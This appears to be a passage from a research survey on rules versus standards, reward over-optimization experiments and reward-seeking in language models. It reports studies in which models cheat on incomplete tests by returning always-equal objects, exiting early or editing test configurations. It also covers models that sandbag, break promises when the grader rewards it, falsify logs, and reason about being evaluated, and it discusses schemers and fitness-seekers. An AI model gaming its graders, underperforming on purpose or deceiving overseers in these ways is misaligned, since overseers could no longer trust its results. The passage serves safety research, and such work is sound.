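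In the second row, the right correction is to charge about 57% of the damage, and in the third row it is about 133%. Doubling the fine is the usual advice for a 50% chance of punishment, but in the second row, doubling the liability for all damage would cut traffic to 4 trains. A regulator therefore needs to know how uncertain firms are before it can tell whether a vague standard makes them too careful or too careless. Craswell and Calfee returned to the subject in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

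Followers can also learn where the threshold of a vague standard lies. According to *Probabilistic Compliance*, the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time, and regulators can counter this by clarifying the law or by stressing that it is still ambiguous. An AI policy may learn the threshold faster than any law firm's clients, because when a grader applies a vague standard to millions of outputs, its scores reveal its threshold and training moves the policy towards it.

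### Keeping the formula secret

The magazine U.S. News publishes the weights behind its ranking of American law schools. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) reports that some schools enrolled fewer full-time students to raise their median test scores, and some created jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures. Hiding the weights might prevent this. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued similarly in 1830 that civil service candidates who can't predict the exam questions have to study everything.

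Suppose a worker has 10 hours to divide between two tasks, and the employer needs both done. The worker produces 1.1 units an hour on the first task and 1 on the second, but only the worker knows these rates. If each unit pays 2, the worker spends all 10 hours on the first task and earns 22. Now suppose the employer instead commits to tossing a coin after the work is done to decide which task pays 4 per unit and which pays nothing. Working only on the first task then earns 44 or 0, while splitting the time evenly earns 22 or 20. A worker who dislikes risk enough will split the time.

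The coin toss replaces the certain 22 a worker could have earned with a gamble worth less to them, so the employer may have to raise the pay to keep the worker. Ederer and colleagues prove that an open formula is better if the worker has no private information, the worker's dislike of risk is too weak, or the employer doesn't gain enough from balanced effort. The hidden formula does best when, for example, the worker only slightly prefers one task.

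Standard reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, so a trained policy resembles a worker who doesn't mind risk. That worker would still specialize, because specializing yields 44 or 0, which averages 22, while splitting effort averages only 21. Randomizing the weights in a reward should therefore do little to balance a policy's effort. If the designer can measure both tasks, it is simpler to reward whichever score is lower. Secrecy is more useful against developers preparing a model for an outside test, because they can't train it on questions they haven't seen.

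### Instructions for AI systems

Written instructions for AI systems raise the same choice. Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, imagines a client who tells an AI financial adviser to maximize her expected wealth at retirement. The adviser takes enormous risks, so its designers tell it to maximize the chance of a comfortable sum instead. The client then retires rich on paper, but she cannot sell her investments without destroying their value. Nay proposes that instructions should invoke a legal standard, the fiduciary duty to act in a client's interest, because courts have already applied it to many situations that nobody had listed. Nay's *Law Informs Code* (2023) goes further and proposes democratically made law as the target for aligning AI with society.

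Nay tested whether language models could apply the fiduciary standard, using thousands of questions built from US court opinions. OpenAI's newest model in January 2023 got 78% right, its previous model got 73%, and a model from 2020 got 27%, which is worse than guessing. The trend suggests that later models would do better. However, recognizing a breach of duty in a court case is different from avoiding one while managing money.

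Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a document it calls a constitution. The 2023 version was a list of short principles. In the 2026 version, Anthropic explains its reasoning at much greater length and weighs clear rules against judgment. It regards rules as more predictable, easier to check and harder for users to manipulate, but more likely to fail in unforeseen situations. It generally prefers judgment, but keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as on helping with weapons that could cause mass casualties. Anthropic also worries that training on a narrow rule may change behaviour elsewhere. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the user, might learn more generally to protect itself at the user's expense.

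OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revises often. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI ranked instructions by authority. Some rules held whatever a developer or user asked, while users could change many of the defaults. OpenAI also included sample replies to difficult requests, and these work somewhat like decided cases in law. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models to judges, who work out what a general rule means from how earlier courts applied it. Examples can therefore make a standard more predictable without turning it into a rule.

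### How consistently models read a rule

People may apply even a plainly worded rule differently. Nay cites an experiment in which 52 programmers separately wrote programs to enforce simple speed limits. Given the same driving data, the programs issued very different numbers and types of traffic citations.

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, turned principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution into 56 rules and asked five openly available language models whether replies in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model's answer differed from the others' in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, a duty to recognize universal equality and a duty to want only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

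Only one of the five models has to dissent for a conversation to count as a disagreement. If each model independently departed from a shared answer just 13% of the time, at least one would do so in half of the conversations. The result still matters for training because developers often use a single model as the grader, and a different grader would reward different replies.

He and his colleagues then tried to reduce the disagreement in two ways. The first was to tell the models how to interpret the rules, using 12 strategies adapted from legal practice, such as reading a rule narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. They tested these strategies on 5,000 conversations, using the five rules the models had disagreed about most. The models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no strategy. Many strategies helped with some rules, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's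 benefit.

The other way was to rewrite the rules. A single model followed each of the 12 strategies in turn, acting as 12 interpreters, and a smaller model proposed new wordings to make them agree. The measure of disagreement is 0 when all the interpreters agree and 1 when they split evenly. If one of the 12 disagrees with the rest, it is about 0.41. The table shows averages over 5,000 conversations that were not used to choose the new wording.

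| Subject of the rule | Original duty | Revised duty | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture and cruelty | Discourage and oppose | Not promote or condone | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, property and reputation | Respect | Not infringe | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and religion | Respect | Not violate | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | Minimize | Prioritize actions that reduce | 0.413 | 0.033 |
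| Long-term risks for humanity | Minimize | Prioritize actions that reduce | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first three revisions replace a duty to act with a prohibition. That probably explains much of the improvement, since few chatbot conversations are about torture. A soup recipe clearly doesn't condone torture, but interpreters can disagree about whether it discourages it. Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most saw no substantial change in meaning for the revisions in the table. He and colleagues accept that consistent readings may still differ from what the rule's author intended. Agreement among the interpreters is a proxy for the intended reading, and the rewriting process optimizes that proxy. One version penalized large edits, much as a KL penalty keeps a policy near its starting point, and its revisions changed the perceived meaning less.

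### Duties for AI developers

Kaplow's inequality implies that standards suit the developers of the most advanced models better than rules do. There are few such developers, they release few major models, and each model differs from the last, so a detailed rule would apply to only a few cases before it became outdated.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, also recommend that governments start with broad principles, supervise closely how developers apply them, and move towards specific rules as safety practices mature. They expect specific rules to be easier to enforce but quick to become outdated and likely to encourage box-ticking. Their approach depends on regulators having enough skilled staff to question a developer's interpretation, so they call for regulators to build that capacity urgently.

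Current law mixes rules and standards. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. This requirement is a standard, although a numerical computing threshold helps decide which models it covers, and a code of practice adds detail. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each developer therefore writes the rules that the state will hold it to, which gives it a reason to promise only what it can easily deliver.

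### Judgment, gaming and verification

Suppose the company with the support assistant stops counting closed tickets and instead asks a reviewer to judge, from a sample of conversations, whether the assistant solved the customer's problem. The stock reply now fails even if the company never thought of it. No list of rules could ensure that. But if the reviewer reads only the conversation, a confident wrong answer may pass, and training will reinforce such answers. Judgment is much harder to game when the reviewer can see the result the leader cares about, for example by calling customers a week later.

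Judgment is also harder for outsiders to verify. Anyone with the records can check whether a developer ran a required test, but two honest reviewers may disagree about whether its safeguards were reasonable. A developer accused of a breach can then point to the reviewer who takes its side. He et al. note that courts limit such disagreement through appeals and precedent, and that AI training has no comparable mechanisms. A developer or regulator could create some similar mechanisms by publishing decided cases and measuring how often new reviewers reach the same decisions. Agreement would not prove the decisions right, because reviewers can make the same mistake.

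A standard also postpones the decision, which brings back the time inconsistency problem, because an official who judges a finished model may be reluctant to block it. A rule written beforehand can prevent this if the official cannot waive it.

Rules are most useful where the harm is severe and the leader can describe the forbidden conduct in advance, as with help in making a particular weapon. Most of what people want from a support assistant or a safety team is too varied to describe in advance. In those cases, discretion can help when the people exercising it know where to look, as it did for factory inspectors in a field experiment in Gujarat, India. A trained policy may have learned to satisfy the grader it trained with, so the final judge should be someone whose scores were not used in training.

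## Experiments that optimize harder against a fixed proxy

To test the predictions about gaming, researchers train the follower on a fixed proxy and keep a separate measure of the true objective that the follower never trains on. They then optimize harder and record both scores. If the true objective is human approval, this is expensive, because people have to judge new answers at every stage.

### A reward model in place of people

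In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human labels by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of these labels, optimized a language model against each proxy, and tracked the gold model's score.

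They used reinforcement learning and also best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-n involves no training, and a larger n means harder optimization. They measured how far each method moved the policy by its KL divergence from the starting policy. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so they took its square root, d. These formulas fitted the gold score, measured from the starting policy's average:

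$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Their values depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β). The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The table uses the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, which put the best-of-n peak at d = 2.

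| n | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested its prediction at n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score fell off less. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, whatever their size.

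Noise in the proxy cannot explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, each with a variance of 1. An answer that scores 4 above average on the proxy is then 2 above average on the gold score, and one that scores 6 is 3 above. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy, but it doesn't fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if the longer answer was better in every training pair, the proxy will keep giving higher scores to longer answers even after extra length stops helping.

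The reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which train a policy directly on comparisons without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found this using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score.

### How far a given amount of data can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, treating the gold scores of possible answers as random draws from a normal distribution. If the comparisons cover m answers to a prompt, a policy that relies on them can do no better than choose the best of the m. On average, that answer scores at most √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean, which is 3.0 for 100 answers and 4.3 for 10,000. Whatever the value of m, a policy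 with a KL divergence of K can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations.

The lower limit applies, so the permitted KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Permitting less wastes data, and permitting more risks over-optimization.

The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The proxies were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and each then chose among up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest gold score roughly followed the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. The plain logarithm explained 99.0%, and only the larger proxies' results distinguished it from the square-root formula. Under either formula, the gold score rises slowly with more data. For example, the square root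 of the logarithm is only 40% higher at 300,000 comparisons than at 600.

The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers an existing model had already written, rather than training a policy. Their rule for the KL divergence therefore still needs to be tested with reinforcement learning, which changes a policy much more than best-of-n does for the same gain.

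### Larger agents and sudden drops

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan and colleagues instead made the follower more capable. They trained agents in four simulations on nine flawed proxies, and increased the networks' parameter counts by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Does true reward fall? | Is the drop sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty on acceleration | No | No |
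| Traffic | Too small a penalty on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Pandemic | Leaves out political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid, a video game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid, a video game | Survival with little shooting, instead of points | No | No |
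| Blood glucose | Health risk instead of cost of treatment | Yes | No |

In one traffic simulation, the agent controls a car that joins a highway from a ramp. The proxy is average speed and the true objective is a short average commute. With small networks, the car merges and slows the other cars a little. Above a certain size, the network learns to stop the car on the ramp. The many cars on the highway then go faster, which raises average speed, but the passengers in the stopped car are stuck and the average commute gets longer. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behavior a phase transition. Results from smaller networks would have given little warning of it.

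Whether larger networks did better or worse in the glucose experiment depends on whose objective counts as the true one. They reduced the patient's risk by giving more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. A patient who can't afford the insulin would be worse off, but one who cares mainly about health would prefer the larger network.

"More capable" can also mean different things. The Riverraid proxy that underweighted smooth movement is one of the four harmless cases in the table, but with longer training on it, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

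In most of the cases Pan and colleagues checked, the proxy and the true reward were still positively correlated after training, so a designer who checked only the correlation would have missed the problem. They also tested three detectors on five tasks, trying to identify bad policies by how differently they acted from a trusted one. Each detector had at least one task where it rated a bad policy more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

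### Language models trained on weak scores

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on a score that counted legal citations, legal jargon and words, but ignored correctness. They tested the model before and after training on 320 yes-or-no legal questions, telling it to end each reply with its answer. Before training, it gave an answer in the required form 90% of the time and got 50% of all the questions right, which is no better than chance. After training, those figures fell to 11% and 7%.

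Sahoo and Shenk interpret this as learned abstention and argue that never answering is the best response to such a score. But a long reply gets the same score whether or not it ends with an answer, so a best response could do either. The missing answers could also be due to a length limit. Replies could be at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and they averaged about 250 in the second half of training. A model that writes until it reaches the limit never gets to an answer that comes last. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot tell the two explanations apart without raising the limit. They also trained only one model, in a single run.

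Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems and scored its programs with an incomplete set of tests. A program could cheat by returning an object that counts as equal to any value, by exiting before a test failed, or by changing the test configuration. The model's pass rate on these tests rose to 86%. Its pass rate on the full tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. By the end, about 65% of its programs scored at least 80% on the incomplete tests and less than 10% on the full ones.

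During training, the researchers also asked the model whether given programs were correct, whether the incomplete tests would accept them, and why. The model learned to judge correctness at about step 27, to predict the tests' verdict at about step 47, and to explain the exploits at about step 103, before it began cheating frequently at about step 164. These abilities helped predict cheating. Among versions of the model that cheated less than 5% of the time, those that did best on the questions cheated 37% of the time 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those that did worst.

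The effect of changing the tests at step 180 depended on how much the new tests covered. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of the three loopholes, the model shifted to the remaining one, using it in 49% to 61% of its programs after 60 steps, depending on which loophole was left open. When they switched to the full tests, cheating fell from 40% to 3%. But when they brought back the incomplete tests after 80 steps, frequent cheating returned within 22 steps.

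*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a similar gap in small grid worlds. Even without training on the task, frontier models scored well on the visible reward and badly on a hidden measure of safety. Training raised the visible reward without improving safety, and sometimes made safety worse.

### How the predictions fared

As theory predicts, aspects of quality that the score leaves out usually fell behind the score as optimization increased. The predicted exception appeared in Riverraid, where agents that learned to survive longer also collected more points. The coding model's full-test results also improved until it found the exploits.

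The evidence on capability is mixed. Larger networks did worse by the true reward with five of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies. But Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, with the gold score peaking at almost the same distance. Pan and colleagues' simulated agents learned from scratch, so a larger network could carry out strategies that a smaller one couldn't. The language models had already learned to imitate good answers, and Gao and colleagues suggest that a larger one may imitate better, but they tested only two sizes.

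They also warned that their curves might break down once models could manipulate the proxy. The coding model did something close to this when it interfered with its tests. Its behavior fits Wang and Huang's conjecture that an agent eventually turns from improving its work to corrupting the evaluation. But the conjecture is about agents of different capability, while the coding experiment followed one model through training.

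The coding experiment shows a limit of the multitask model, in which an agent spreads its effort smoothly across tasks. If one loophole is enough for full marks, closing the others makes little difference. Only the full tests nearly eliminated cheating. None of these experiments varied the number of tools available to a model, so they do not test Wang and Huang's prediction that unscored quality declines as the number of tools grows.

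Stopping the coding model near step 100 would have preserved its 49% pass rate, but a developer without the full tests would not know when to stop. A KL penalty doesn't solve this problem. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They note that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

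Other limits on training did better. In every environment tested for *Correlated Proxies*, penalizing changes in the situations a policy reaches gave a higher true reward than penalizing changes in its individual choices, as theory predicts for long tasks. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* trains the policy against the worst reward that is still correlated with the proxy. In five environments, this gave better worst-case results than penalizing changes in situations. That is expected, since the method optimizes for the worst case, but its average results were also higher and varied less over a wide range of correlations, which is stronger evidence for the method. Both papers tested proxies prone to hacking, so they don't show how much these limits reduce true reward when the proxy is sound.

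*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) limits the direction in which training moves the model instead of how far it moves. The method keeps each update within a set of trusted directions, because in runs where the model hacked its reward, updates turned sharply away from those directions.

The leader can also refit the proxy as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculate that k evenly spaced refits would add βd log k to the gold score. With β = 0.25 and d = 2, 4 refits would add 0.69 and 16 would add 1.39. This assumes that α and β stay the same after each refit, which they did not test. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), refitting with new human feedback slows over-optimization but brings smaller gains each time.

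### What a simulated objective leaves out

A gold model lets researchers change one factor at a time and see how a learned score diverges from whatever produced its labels. It can't show how far the labels themselves are from what people want, which Gao and colleagues call their main limitation. They cite a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. A gold model that made the same mistake as the people in that experiment would have counted this as a success.

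Gold and proxy models may also make the same mistakes, since both are neural networks trained on similar text. If the gold model overrates the same answers as the proxy, the measured fall will be too small. Aouad and colleagues used gold and proxy models from different families, which probably reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The full tests in the coding experiment are closer to a real objective because they run the program. But a developer with such tests can train on them directly, as Beigi and colleagues did when they switched to them. Over-optimization matters most for aims that nobody can check this way, where researchers have to rely on a model's judgement or pay people to judge.

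Pan and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which Stiennon and colleagues optimized a policy too far against a learned reward for writing summaries, and people judged the resulting summaries to be worse. This supports the prediction that quality eventually falls, but it doesn't show that the fitted curves hold for human judgement.

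## Experiments on whether models act on what they believe is rewarded

Suppose the company with the support assistant trains two versions of it on the same score, closed tickets minus 2 for each reopened one. Both end up solving 5 tickets a day, so their work looks the same, but the first has learned to solve customers' problems and the second has learned to work out what the score counts and do that. If both then read a memo announcing that reopened tickets no longer count, the first will carry on as before and the second will start sending the stock reply.

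"The follower best-responds" can mean two things. Training may select behaviour that scores well, which makes the policy look like a best responder on its training tasks. Or the policy may be reward-seeking, meaning that it represents what the grader rewards and changes its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader change. Most over-optimization experiments give evidence only about selection. The coding model that cheated on weak tests had also learned to predict their results, but that alone doesn't show that it cheated because of those predictions.

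### What the reward does during training

Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods. In the simplest version, the policy takes an action a in situation s, the grader gives a reward R, and the program changes the policy's parameters θ by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where η is a step size and the gradient is the direction that makes the action more likely. The reward only scales the change. The network doesn't receive it as an input, and nothing in the formula requires the network to have a concept of it.

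Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* starts from this mechanism. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. If the task is eating pizza, a reward optimizer would skip the pizza and take the reward. Turner argues that training on reward gives little reason to expect such agents. An assistant rewarded for solving tickets may just have become good at solving tickets.

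Turner later added that the argument covers only policy-gradient methods without a model of the environment. It doesn't cover an agent that searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward, since that agent aims at reward, or at its own prediction of reward. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target?* describes the writer Gwern's opposing view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments.

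Turner's case is harder to apply to language models. Their pretraining text covers graders, tests and reinforcement learning, so they already have the concept of reward before any reward training begins. Training could strengthen the use of that concept wherever it leads to higher scores. Whether this happens has to be tested by experiment, because it can't be derived from the update formula.

### Ties that training leaves open

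*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent earned a reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right end of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the policy stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than the intended goal.

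If the coin is worth 10, running right and heading for the coin both score 10 in every training level. They are tied best responses, like the two equally good routes to a single rewarded square in the reward designer's problem. The learning process broke the tie against the designer, whereas a strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that ties are broken in her favor. She could remove the tie by moving the coin around during training, so that running right often misses it.

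Højmark and colleagues argue that this remedy may fail against reward-seeking. A policy that predicts the grader correctly will score as well as an aligned one in every new level the designer adds, so training does not penalize it.

The behavioral selection model is a hypothesis about how training breaks these ties. Its author sets it out in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, published by an AI safety organisation. The model asks which motives produce behaviour that training reinforces, and therefore shape what the system does in deployment, when people use it. A motive here is whatever would let an observer predict the system's choices in new situations. Three families can score equally well in training:

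- Fitness-seekers pursue being selected, or something close to it such as reward.
- Schemers pursue a long-term goal, and play along in training because that keeps them in a position to pursue it later.
- Mixtures of narrower motives and habits, which Redwood Research calls kludges, happen to add up to high-scoring behaviour.

Fitness-seekers and schemers each have one aim that applies everywhere, so training on varied tasks may reinforce that aim more often than a habit that helps in only one place. A schemer must also reason, in effect, that it should seek reward only while doing so serves its goal. This reasoning never changes a decision during training, so it may fade, leaving a fitness-seeker. No measurements support these plausibility arguments, and Redwood Research expects that real systems won't fit the categories neatly.

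Fitness-seekers also differ in which reward they seek. Episode-seekers would care about the total reward of an episode, which is a set of actions that share a reward. Return-seekers would care about the return on each action, which discounts later rewards. If the discount factor is 0.5 and the choice is between 2 points now and 3 points one step later, an episode-seeker waits for the 3, while a return-seeker values them at 1.5 and takes the 2. When a single reward arrives at the end of the episode, as is standard for language models, the two kinds behave identically. Influence-seekers want to keep shaping the system's behaviour in deployment, and would give up reward to do so.

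Redwood Research proposes "honest tests" to expose some of these motives, in which developers truthfully offer a model full control over its own training in an isolated container and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The table applies the model's predictions to the support assistant.

| What drives the assistant | In training | If it comes to believe that the grader now rewards quick closing | If it believes an honest offer to control its reward |
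|---|---|---|---|
| Solving customers' problems | Solves tickets | Solves tickets | Leaves the reward alone |
| A mixture of habits | Solves tickets | Probably solves tickets | Probably leaves it alone |
| Reward on the episode | Solves tickets | Closes quickly | Sets it to the maximum |
| Influence in deployment | Solves tickets | Closes quickly, if scores decide what gets deployed | Leaves it alone |
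| A long-term goal | Solves tickets | Closes quickly, if scores decide what gets deployed | Leaves it alone |

Changing the assistant's beliefs about the grader would separate the top two rows from the others, but it wouldn't distinguish an assistant that wants reward from a schemer. The honest test could tell those two apart, but only if the model trusts the offer. Redwood Research warns that training against failures on the test may teach the model to disbelieve the offer, or may replace reward-seekers with influence-seekers, which are harder to notice.

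### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, ran the experiment in the table's third column. They use "belief" to mean a claim that the model can recall and that affects what it does. They measure reward-seeking by how much the model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader's preferences change.

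The simplest way to change a belief would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may doubt the statement or treat it as a test. When Højmark and colleagues tried this, one model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Its answer looked like loyalty to users and was the opposite. They therefore put the belief into the model's parameters instead:

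1. They picked two equally good ways to write code, such as building a list with an explicit loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension.
2. They generated about 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers, describing a world in which the grader rewards comprehensions. A matching set described users who prefer loops.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on both sets, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
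4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used comprehensions.

The documents describe what people and graders reward and never show a model acting on it, so a model can't produce the effect by imitation. Let R(G_f, D_¬f) be how often feature f appears when the grader G prefers it and the opposing party D prefers the alternative. The grader gap is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

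If the first copy uses comprehensions 90% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 70 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of 0, and one that follows users has a negative gap. Højmark and colleagues average over many tasks using log-odds instead, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), because a rate near 0% or 100% cannot move much closer to that limit. A rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 90% to 96% both count as an increase of about 1.

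The documents need to include an opposing party's preference. In early trials, they covered only one party's preference, and models assumed that the others shared it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that European Union law favoured comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law, and switched to comprehensions. Similarly, a model that aims to please users may adopt whatever the grader likes because it assumes that users like it too.

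#### Does the measure find what it should?

Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the party it was trained to please in every comparison. The version trained to please the grader favoured it over users by 81 points. On three harder sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. This may reflect a problem with the training rather than the measure, because the original model already favoured the grader and this version had learned its role least well. All three versions were trained on a small number of examples, so their preferences may be shallower than those produced by long reinforcement learning.

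A more independent check used models that Redwood Research had trained on programming problems and that had learned to pass by editing the test files. The table gives the grader gap, in points, on the choice between comprehensions and loops, averaged across three opponents: users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law.

| Model | Before reward-hacking training | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
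| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the training seems to have increased a general sensitivity to graders. Redwood Research had separately judged that the first model learned reward-seeking faster than the second, which is consistent with these results. Kimi's low figures are harder to interpret because another company built it, so OpenAI's grader and leadership are less relevant to it.

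#### Checkpoints of o3

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model. The run trained only capabilities, and none of the checkpoints had safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and both directions. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap between the grader and each of the other parties grew from early to late training. The gaps among users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but the results were mixed on the other two.

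Another experiment tested a choice with moral weight. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that demands honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership demands that the task be finished.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
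|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

Before any fine-tuning, the late checkpoint already broke its promise about as often as it did after being told that the grader rewards finishing. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from telling it that the grader rewards honesty. A similar pattern appeared in a second test, which pressures the model to falsify regulatory reports.

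The late checkpoint responded to what it had learned about the grader without receiving any new reward, whereas a policy merely shaped by training responds only to further training, not to an announcement. A follower like the late checkpoint resembles the firms in the economic models. The leader's credibility then matters, because the follower acts on the reward it expects rather than the one the leader intends to give.

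#### Limits and objections

The evidence on o3 comes from one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. These checkpoints had no safety training, so their rates aren't estimates for the released o3. They also had less reason than a finished product to defer to the company's leadership, especially about quotation marks.

The increase might only mean that later checkpoints absorb the documents better. The flat gaps among the other parties don't rule this out, because a model that is indifferent between users and EU law would show no gap however well it learned the documents. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and judged that none accounts for the increase. Their method needed much adjustment before it worked, and models often failed to recall the documents on complex tasks. A small gap in a new model could therefore mean either little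 reward-seeking or a poor set of documents. Future models may also notice that someone has implanted a belief.

Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, so the results are compatible with the objection of some daily users that they rarely see these models try to satisfy a grader. Many of the behaviours users complain about, such as stock phrases that persist after they ask the model to stop, look more like habits. The grader gap can't detect habits, because habits don't change with the model's beliefs, so a model with no gap could still have learned plenty of bad behaviour.

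### Reasoning about the grader out loud

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, which gives researchers another way to look for reward-seeking. *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, by OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), studies the same o3 run. It defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt. For example, a model fixing a bug metagames if it reasons about whether hidden tests will run afterwards, whether or not its guess is right.

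During capabilities training, the share of alignment-test samples in which the model explicitly remarked that the scenario looked like an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the model wasn't training on such tests. On capability tests, the share of samples with such remarks stayed at zero. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because it also appeared on a test where reasoning length stayed roughly constant.

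In one test of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), the model read that a score above some threshold would block its deployment, and its reasoning about being in an evaluation increased over training. This reasoning did not increase when the model read instead that a score below the threshold would block deployment.

This reasoning is weakly linked to bad behaviour. In a survey about power-seeking, the model reasoned increasingly about oversight, but its rate of misaligned answers ended close to where it started. The comparison between the model at the end of capabilities training and the released o3 does not show a clear link either.

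| Test | Metagaming, end of capabilities training | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, end of capabilities training | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

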